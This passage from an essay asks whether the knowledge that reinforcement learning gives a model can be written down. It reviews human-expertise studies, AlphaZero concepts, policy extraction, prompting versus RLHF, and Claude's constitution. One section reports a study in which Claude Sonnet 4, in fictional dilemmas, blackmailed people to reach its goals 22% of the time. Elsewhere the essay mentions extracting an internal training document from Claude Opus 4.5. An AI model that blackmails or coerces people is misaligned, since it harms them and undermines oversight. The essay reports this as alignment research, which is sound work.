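In chick sexing, a single visible feature accounted for most of the decisions. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the feature in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. The novices could use the rule as soon as they read it, because they already knew how to tell a round shape from a flat one. The laser, by contrast, depended on the length of a lead, the properties of a transformer and an unknown number of other details. A visitor could copy these without knowing which mattered.

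The two studies also measured success differently. Someone with an incomplete rule can still sort most chicks correctly, but a laser with one serious fault doesn't work at all. If Biederman and Shiffrar had required 99% accuracy, as some hatcheries did, their sheet would have counted as a failure. If Collins had counted how many parts of the laser each group got right from the papers, the papers might have looked useful. A prompt for a language model may likewise look much better on a test with partial credit than on one that accepts only a finished proof or a working program.

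If RL mainly taught a model to attend to one thing, the chick experiment suggests that a short prompt will recover much of the gain. The model need not be able to write that prompt itself. In that experiment, the researchers wrote the instructions after Carlson showed them where to look.

### The sugar factory

Having a rule in words and being able to act well can also come apart within one person. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested this partly with a simulated sugar factory. In each round the player chooses how many workers to employ, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. The player does not see the equation that determines output:

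new output = 2 × workers − previous output + random error

Output is in thousands of tons, workers are in hundreds, and the error is −1, 0 or +1. Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons, the player employs 800 workers, and the error is always 0. The factory then produces 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If the player keeps 800 workers, output drops to 6,000 tons in the next round and then returns to 10,000.

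Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud while playing. Language models do something similar when they write a chain of thought before acting, which may help them use instructions they would otherwise ignore.

Practice did not make anyone very good at running the factory. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey had 20 volunteers play two sets of 40 rounds and counted any output within 1,000 tons of the target as correct. The average rose from 8.2 correct rounds in the first set to 13.0 in the second. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) found a smaller rise, from 7.6 to 9.1 rounds out of 30, which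 could have been due to chance. Yet a player needs only one instruction to do well: choose a workforce halfway between the last output and the target. If the last output was 7,000 tons, this means choosing 800 workers, which gives 9,000 tons. A player who followed this instruction would be correct in about 33 rounds out of 40, far more than Dienes and Fahey's volunteers managed with practice.

The players may not have learned any general rule. Dienes and Fahey argue that the players remembered what had worked in particular situations. When the players later had to choose a workforce for various levels of output, they were right 26% of the time for levels they had met during the game and 7% of the time for levels they had not. A list of past successes might therefore have captured most of what they knew.

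Such a list can stop helping when the goal changes. In a version of the task with a nuclear reactor in place of the factory, students who first memorised the correct setting for every temperature did far better than students who had only practised. They lost this advantage when the target temperature changed, although they could have corrected the list by adding the same amount to every setting.

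Psychologists disagree about whether the players' knowledge could be put into words. Buchner and colleagues point out that a good player keeps the factory near its target and so sees little of how it behaves elsewhere, while the questions cover its whole range. In the second half of their first experiment, students who had seen a greater variety of changes answered more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.37) but hit the target less often (−0.40). Shanks and St. John, in *Implicit learning*, find almost no evidence that people can learn without being aware of it. *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (Geddes, 1997) used a closely related task and found that people could describe the underlying rule if they had been trying to find a pattern rather than hit a target.

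A 1989 experiment by the psychologist W. B. Stanley and colleagues comes closest to testing what a learner can pass on. As Dienes and Fahey describe it, players stopped after every ten rounds to give complete instructions, which other people then tried to follow. When a player's results suddenly improved, the instructions did not improve at the same time. They helped others only if the player gave them at least 40 rounds after the improvement.

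People keep thinking about what they are doing, but GRPO includes no such reflection, so waiting might not help an RL-trained model explain itself better. Geddes's result suggests having the learner look for patterns during training, which is close to Karpathy's proposal for system prompt learning.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons regularly have to explain their skills to trainees. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the experts said with a list of 46 items they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons.

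On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In separate interviews, they mentioned 44% of the items without prompting and 66% after structured questions. Richard Clark, one of the researchers, has estimated that experts typically omit about 70% of what a learner needs.

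With only three experts and one operation, the exact percentages mean little. Trainees could also see some of what the experts did not mention. But the effect of questioning matches McDermott's experience with XCON, whose experts could supply a missing rule once they saw a specific mistake. Much of what surgeons omit is therefore relational knowledge, and a good interviewer can recover some of it.

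A fuller description can still leave out the hardest part. Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice* quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande on removing an appendix. Gawande describes a routine operation in a few sentences but needs much more space for the complications. An infected appendix may stick to the organs around it, and the surgeon can free it with any of several instruments, tilt the table so that gravity helps, or pull hard. Commoncog regards so many exceptions as a sign of tacit knowledge. Gawande wrote the exceptions down, but he did not explain how to choose between pulling hard and using scissors.

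If an RL-trained model writes down its own methods, the description will probably have similar gaps, covering what to do more reliably than when to do it. Researchers can look for these gaps by giving the description to the model as it was before RL and seeing where its rollouts go wrong.

### How a model differs from a human pupil

A language model lacks some of the human limits that make knowledge somatic. Its prompt remains available at every token, so it can apply a tedious rule at every step of a task without tiring or having to memorise the rule. A model may therefore be able to learn from words some skills that people can learn only through practice.

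However, a description is useful to a model only if it is in terms the model can already act on. The complete list of weight changes from an RL run describes exactly what the training did, but it would be as useless in the starting model's prompt as the cycling rule is to a child. Some of what RL teaches may have no short description that the starting model could use.

Human pupils can also turn instructions into habits, as the Dreyfus brothers' learner driver does. A model with fixed weights does not improve this way, however often it reads the same prompt. The laser builders had months to practise and still failed without help from someone who had succeeded. The novice chick sexers took their test right after reading the instructions, much as a prompted model does, but they needed to learn only one visual distinction. Many of the tasks developers use for RL require hundreds of dependent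 steps, so a prompt that works for one judgement may not be enough for the whole task.

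## AlphaZero's chess knowledge and game policies rewritten as programs

Unlike the surgeons and the laser builders, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, cannot answer questions about what it knows. It learned by playing against itself, without human games or advice, so anyone who wants its knowledge in words has to write the description themselves.

### How AlphaZero learns

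AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first, both are little better than random. Before each move, the program runs a search that plays out many continuations, concentrating on moves the network rates highly. The search usually chooses a better move than the network would alone, because it can reveal, for example, that a capture the network favors loses the queen three moves later. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. Later searches start from these improved predictions, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

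AlphaZero's training produces no text, but chess textbooks already cover some of what it teaches. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and the concepts of human players. Whether people can learn the rest is a harder question.

### Finding concepts that have no name

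*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Knowledge from late in training should matter most in these positions. In each one, the search had selected one line of play over others.

As the network processes a position, each layer produces numbers called activations. The researchers looked for one weight per activation, with as many weights as possible equal to zero, so that the preferred line had a higher weighted total than the rejected lines at every step. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after the first move of the preferred line and 4, 3 and 1 after the first move of a rejected line. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3, so they pass at this step.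 Weights that pass at every step define a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers treat as a candidate concept. They can't tell from the weights what the concept is, only that the preferred line has more of it than the rejected lines.

Many candidate concepts were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. To filter these out, the researchers collected other positions that fitted each candidate and tried to teach it to a student network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned the remaining concepts faster from positions that fitted them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

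The last filter tested the concepts for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passed is less typical of human games, though people might still know about it.

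### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

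| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper prints a rise of 6% for the fourth player, but its own counts give about 9 points.

All four improved, but the sample is tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and scores were as likely to rise as to fall, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

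The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The chick-sexing experiment included novices who got no instructions, but here everyone saw AlphaZero's lines. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move, which would help with any concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions could have settled the matter. The student networks had such a comparison, so the evidence that a concept's own examples teach that concept is much stronger for networks than for people.

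### Why the puzzles had no captions

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king five moves later.

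The researchers describe the shared concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit many good chess moves, and a player couldn't use it to decide when to put the bishop on g5. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterward.

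The examples may therefore have conveyed something that the description leaves out. But no player tried to learn from a description alone, so the evidence that these concepts are hard to put into words is that the researchers struggled to describe them. Their method does not produce written explanations, and a strong chess writer with more time might have described the concepts better. The lines of moves are also a kind of text, and they could go into a prompt as worked examples.

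### VIPER: turning a network into a flow chart

Simpler games give nearly the opposite result. In RL, a *policy* is whatever chooses the action in each situation, whether it is a neural network or a list of rules. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, converted trained networks into decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions such as "is the ball above the paddle?" Their procedure, VIPER, works as follows:

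1. The trained network plays, and the program records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm builds a tree that predicts those actions.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided, so the program records what the network would do there and adds these cases to the data.
4. The program builds a new tree from all the data, repeats the cycle, and keeps the best tree.

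An older method called DAGGER does much the same but gives every mistake equal weight. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake would lower the score more. Suppose a network playing Pong predicts a final score of 20. The worst action might reduce this to 19.9 when the ball is far away, but to 19 when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER then samples the second situation ten times as often when it builds the tree.

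| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Each node in a tree is either a question or an action. The pole-balancing tree has one question and two actions, so what the network needed for a perfect score can be written in one sentence.

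In Atari Pong, a VIPER decision tree with 31 nodes won as many points as it lost. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and a perfect score took 769 nodes. XCON likewise needed more rules for its special cases than for its basic task. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, so the size of a tree depends heavily on the algorithm used to find it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

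Explicit rules are useful in practice because people can check and repair them. The simplified Pong tree had a perfect score, but an automatic proof tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, and the tool then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

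The larger trees are explicit but hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind a single decision, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The Atari tree also had an advantage over the network it copied, because people had chosen and named its inputs in advance. It received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, while the network worked from the screen image.

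### Language models that write the policy

In more recent work, a language model writes the policy as a program, tries it, and revises it, without starting from a trained network. This tests whether a good set of rules exists for the task, not whether anyone can describe what a particular network learned.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects in six Atari games. One of its early Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After reading a record of the game, the model changed the target to

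target height = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

If the ball is at 100 and moving 3 pixels per step, the paddle now aims for 115. The model also halved the distance at which the paddle stops adjusting. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. VIPER needed far more nodes partly because each test in its trees compares one measurement with a fixed number. Such a tree can only approximate the ball's future position in small steps, while a program can calculate it in one line.

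Across the six games, 72% of revisions scored below the best earlier program in the same run, so the method depended on keeping the best version. The reported scores are from the best game in each run, so they don't show how consistently a program plays.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, had Gemini 3 Pro write policies for 19 tasks from a description of the situation, the possible actions and the reward. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra more help by letting it read the simulation's source code. The three studies compared the programs with standard RL algorithms, such as PPO, that started from scratch.

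| Study | Programs did at least as well | RL did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues (Atari) | Space Invaders, Asterix, Fishing Derby | Pong, Breakout, Freeway |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | Mazes, robot-arm tasks, insulin dosing, pandemic rules, motorway merging, two of six joint-control tasks | Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah, Inverted Pendulum |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grid puzzles, lunar landing, three of four StarCraft battles, most coordination tasks | One StarCraft battle, one communication task, two-legged walking; on average, running and robot-hand tasks learned from recorded data |

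The 15 tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill count as matches or wins include two grid worlds where both methods failed. The player had to visit two special squares in the right order before reaching the goal, and neither method discovered this in thousands of attempts. Once the researchers put the requirement in the prompt, the model wrote a program that met it.

These comparisons favour the language models, whose pretraining data described many of the tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced a maze from public documentation, so the researchers drew a new one. They treat this prior knowledge as part of what they are testing, which is reasonable if the goal is to choose a method. But it makes the results weak evidence about how much RL teaches a model that already has this knowledge.

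Some of the programs are easy to put into words. In one StarCraft battle, GPT-6 Astra's program makes long-range fighters retreat when an enemy close-combat fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if they have just fired. The close-combat fighters all rank targets by the same rule, so they converge on one enemy without communicating. Across the four battles, an average of 35% of the program's units died, compared with 84% for the standard RL method.

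Other programs contain hardly any rules. For the half-cheetah, Zhang and colleagues' agent fitted a statistical formula that predicts the next action from recorded ones. A person who reads the code learns almost nothing about how to run. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 named useful quantities, such as body posture, forward motion and the difference between the limbs, and a random search found the weights that turned them into joint forces. The median half-cheetah score across runs was 3,959, close to that of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, though the two studies may have used different versions of the simulation.

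### Too many rules, or no names for them

Much of the difference between these results comes from how many rules each task needs. A program can balance a pole by checking one condition and play Pong well with a few lines of code, but controlling many joints at once depends on many exact numbers, so writing code reduces the training needed only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' agent learned to fetch a key and open a door in 1,789 steps of experience, while the best RL method needed 400,000. For two-legged walking, their agent needed about 530,000 steps, only 16% fewer than PPO.

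Vocabulary also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's model did well with robot arms when its actions were hand movements, but mostly did badly when it had to set the force at each joint. People have far more words for where a hand should go than for how hard a knee should push from moment to moment.

Naming the raw inputs is not enough, however, because the combinations of pieces and squares that decide AlphaZero's moves often have no names. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level network. That network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

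These obstacles can occur separately. An AlphaZero concept is compact, a single direction with few non-zero weights, but no word for it exists. The half-cheetah tree uses only measurements that people have named, but its 9,757 nodes are far too many to follow. Examples seem to have helped the grandmasters with unnamed concepts, but they would not make the tree easier to follow. A language model could probably use such a tree only by running it as a program.

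## Written principles in place of training on human preferences

People can describe how a chatbot should behave with words such as "helpful", "honest", "polite" and "brief", though they have no words for many of AlphaZero's concepts. Companies still teach much of this behavior by collecting people's choices between answers, usually without their reasons. If a page of text could produce the same behavior, much of this training would be unnecessary.

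### How choices become a reward

An annotator reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula is

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator will pick A. If the annotator picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After the reward model has been trained on many thousands of these choices, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

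This process leaves out the annotator's reasons, and two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she wanted small classes, not that she chose the name that comes first in the alphabet. The standard formula treats both explanations as equally plausible. A reward model may therefore come to favour length or flattery because the chosen answers happened to have more of it.

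### URIAL: a page of rules and three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much this kind of training changes. They compared Meta's Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, with its chat version, which Meta had also fine-tuned and put through RLHF. For each token in the chat model's answers to 1,000 questions, they checked how highly the pretrained model ranked it, given the text before it. The pretrained model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that had changed most mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

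These figures understate the training's importance. At each point the pretrained model was given everything the chat model had written so far, so it could easily continue a refusal the chat model had begun. One changed token near the start can determine whether the user gets any help.

If the difference is mainly style, a prompt might supply it. The researchers wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with example answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open warmly, list numbered points where appropriate, and end with a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the models' answers to the 1,000 questions from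 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety.

| Pretrained model | Question only | With URIAL | Meta's chat version | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 105% |

On the larger model, a page and a half of text did slightly better than Meta's training. That training included fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the table doesn't show how much RL contributed.

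### The gap that remained

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 marks both answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
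| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did about as well as Llama-2's training but much worse than Llama-3's, especially on follow-up questions. Its examples didn't contain any, which explains part of the gap. With two-part examples, the follow-up score of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.71, about a point below the tuned version's 7.73.

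Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the software settings Lin and colleagues used, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first answers in MT-Bench with no prompt, 6.95 with URIAL and 8.27 after Meta's tuning, so URIAL recovered about 35% of the gain from tuning. Adding three more examples raised the score to 7.81, or 77% of the gain. A search program had chosen these examples for their effect on MT-Bench scores, so they would probably help less on other questions.

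Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the written rules barely changed the scores of Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, while removing examples lowered its first-answer scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three example answers without their questions worked almost as well as the full examples (6.83 against 6.95). Pairing the questions with answers from unrelated subjects, in the wrong style, cut the score to 3.73. The examples therefore served largely to cue a writing style. URIAL shows that a short text can produce much of a chatbot's manner, but it is poor evidence that written principles can do so.

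### Inverse Constitutional AI: from choices back to rules

A better test of principles is to find out whether a few rules can reproduce people's choices. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and look for the list. Their procedure has five steps:

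1. A language model sees each pair of answers with the annotator's choice and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. One of its two prompts says that the annotator was looking for bad answers, so that the list also includes unflattering rules.
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and says which answer the rule favours, or that it doesn't apply.
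5. The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

Suppose an annotator prefers egg-boiling instructions in numbered steps to the same instructions in a paragraph. The model might generate the rule "Select the response that provides a numbered list". If this rule applies to 20 of 65 pairs and matches the annotators' choices on 14 of them, it scores 14 − 6 = 8. A politeness rule that applies to 50 pairs and matches on 26 scores 26 − 24 = 2.

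Finally, a language model receives the surviving rules and chooses between the answers itself. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Whose choices | Agreement without the rules | Agreement with the rules | Tested on new pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, majority of four annotators | 73% | 68% | Yes |
| The same choices, reversed | 27% | 66% | Yes |
| PRISM, people from one region | 58% | 77% | No |
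| PRISM, people from another region | 57% | 61% | No |
| One Chatbot Arena user | 83% | 93% | No |
| Another Chatbot Arena user | 89% | 94% | No |

GPT-4o agreed with the AlpacaEval annotators slightly more often without the rules, because its training had already taught it similar preferences. When every annotator choice was reversed to remove this advantage, the rules raised agreement by 39 points. But GPT-4o could have scored 72% on the reversed choices by always picking the answer it would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few rules that contradict a model's usual preferences can bring out an "opposite persona", which also chooses the worse answer where no rule applies. The rules may therefore have raised agreement only by prompting GPT-4o to reverse its usual choices.

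The results from individual users and regions avoid this problem, but they rest on very few choices (9 and 12 for the two users). Results also depend on which model is given the rules. With the same rules for the reversed choices, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 39%.

### The missing third

GPT-4o, given five rules, failed to reproduce about a third of the AlpacaEval choices. Disagreement between people may explain much of this. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, found that one annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time, so GPT-4o did about as well as a person. No set of rules can predict careless or random choices, or satisfy two people who want different things.

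The method itself also loses some of the information in the choices. Findeis and colleagues built a set of choices from three invented rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. These choices contained no disagreement, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced only 87% of them when given the rules that the procedure found. The final prompt also tells the model to choose at random when no rule applies, so it does not use its own judgement in those cases.

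Unstated criteria account for at least some of the remainder. Without any rules, GPT-4o predicted the AlpacaEval majority 73% of the time, so about four points of agreement came from criteria the rules left out. The true loss may be larger, since GPT-4o must also miss some of the annotators' criteria.

A rule can predict annotators' choices well without being the reason for them. In AlpacaEval, a rule favouring the answer with a numbered list matched the annotators' choice 73% of the time when it applied. Annotators may like lists, or the better answers may happen to contain them.

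### Naming the features in larger datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a network to find the differences between answers before naming them. They convert each answer in a pair into a vector that represents its meaning and subtract one vector from the other. A small network then learns to represent each difference with about four active features out of 32. For each feature, a language model receives five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

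Across seven datasets of mostly subjective questions, the features provided about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. This figure overstates how much of a reward model people can put into words, because the prediction uses the features' numerical values, which the descriptions only approximate. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

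An accurate description of people's preferences can also make a bad rule. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the answers, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to the environment seemed an unlikely reason, because most of the annotators leaned to the political centre or left. A rule like "Don't bring up the environment" would fit these choices but fail on a question about recycling.

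Some preference datasets contradict each other about refusals. Annotators for one of Anthropic's datasets preferred the model to turn down violent or illegal requests, while users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, chose refusals far less often, even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena choices that most strongly favoured harmful answers and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, without a clear loss elsewhere. They could make this correction because the preference against refusals was a named feature, so they knew what to look for.

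Chatbot answers seem harder to describe than many other things people choose between. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons for choosing each option and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as how private an action is or how floral a wine smells. These dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% among chatbot answers. Much of the missing variation may not affect anyone's choice, so these percentages don't measure how much of people's preferences the dimensions miss.

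### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, starts with a written text and trains the model on it. An early version was a list of separate principles. Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mostly gives reasons, with firm rules for a few cases where a mistake would be especially serious, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

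The authors give two arguments for this. They think Claude is capable enough to use judgement, as experienced professionals do, without a checklist. They also think training a model on unexplained rules generalises badly. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions. If Claude learned to do this even when it didn't help, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children worked in ordinary cases without a stated reason, but a model trained on a rule may infer the wrong reason for it.

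Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes documents about it, conversations in which it matters, and answers that follow it. Claude also ranks possible answers, and these rankings can replace the annotators' choices in RLHF. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Richard Weiss had already got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The published constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

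### Why train on a text the model could simply read

A prompt of that length would take up space in every conversation, and its effect would end whenever someone removed it. Training a model on the text avoids both problems, and Anthropic's experiments suggest it also affects how the model generalises from the rest of its training. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), models that first trained on documents about different sets of principles could have different values after identical fine-tuning.

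Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested what a model learns from reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone to reach its goal, and it behaved badly 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then had Claude write new examples with instructions in the system prompt, and deleted the instructions before training. The new examples discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them reduced bad behaviour to about 3%.

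In the most efficient training data, Claude advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. This data reduced the rate to about 1% with one-tenth as much text as the original examples. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

In both experiments, written instructions improved the answers before any weights changed. Training preserved the improvement after the instructions were removed. The rewriting step also gave Claude a draft and the right section of the constitution to check it against, whereas a model with the whole constitution in its prompt would have to find that section itself.

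Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, directly compared giving a model a constitution as a prompt with using the constitution to train it. Their constitutions describe an agent with a precise level of caution about money. It values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would take a guaranteed $40 over that gamble, but it would turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 75% chance of $600. In one condition, the model had the constitution in its system prompt. In the other, a copy without the constitution was trained to match the prompted copy's token probabilities, which directly reduced the KL divergence between them.

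The prompt worked well on all four models. With questions in the standard format, training almost matched it on the two Gemma models but achieved much less on the two Qwen models. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely", the best trained version of each Qwen model did better than the prompted one. Training therefore sometimes loses part of what a prompt achieves, but it sometimes makes the behaviour hold up better in new situations. It also unintentionally made all four models favour immediate rewards more.

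These models could act on a written description of a character because earlier training had taught them to follow instructions. URIAL's rules had almost no effect on a pretrained Mistral model, which needed examples. Ryle's point that following any instruction takes some prior skill applies here. A page of principles can greatly change the conduct of a model that has learned to follow principles, but it can't replace the training that taught the model to do so.

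## Optimised prompts compared with RL on the same tasks

People wrote Claude's constitution by hand, but prompt optimisation can write instructions automatically for a task that has a score. It can use the same model and tasks as an RL run, so the two methods can be compared directly. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared them on six tasks, and the optimised prompts scored higher than RL on average.

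### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, begins with a pool that contains one simple prompt. It then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model with it on three training tasks.
2. A scoring program returns a score for each attempt and, where possible, a comment, such as an error message or a list of the documents the model failed to find.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the comments, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
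4. The original model tries the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the new prompt.
5. Otherwise, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

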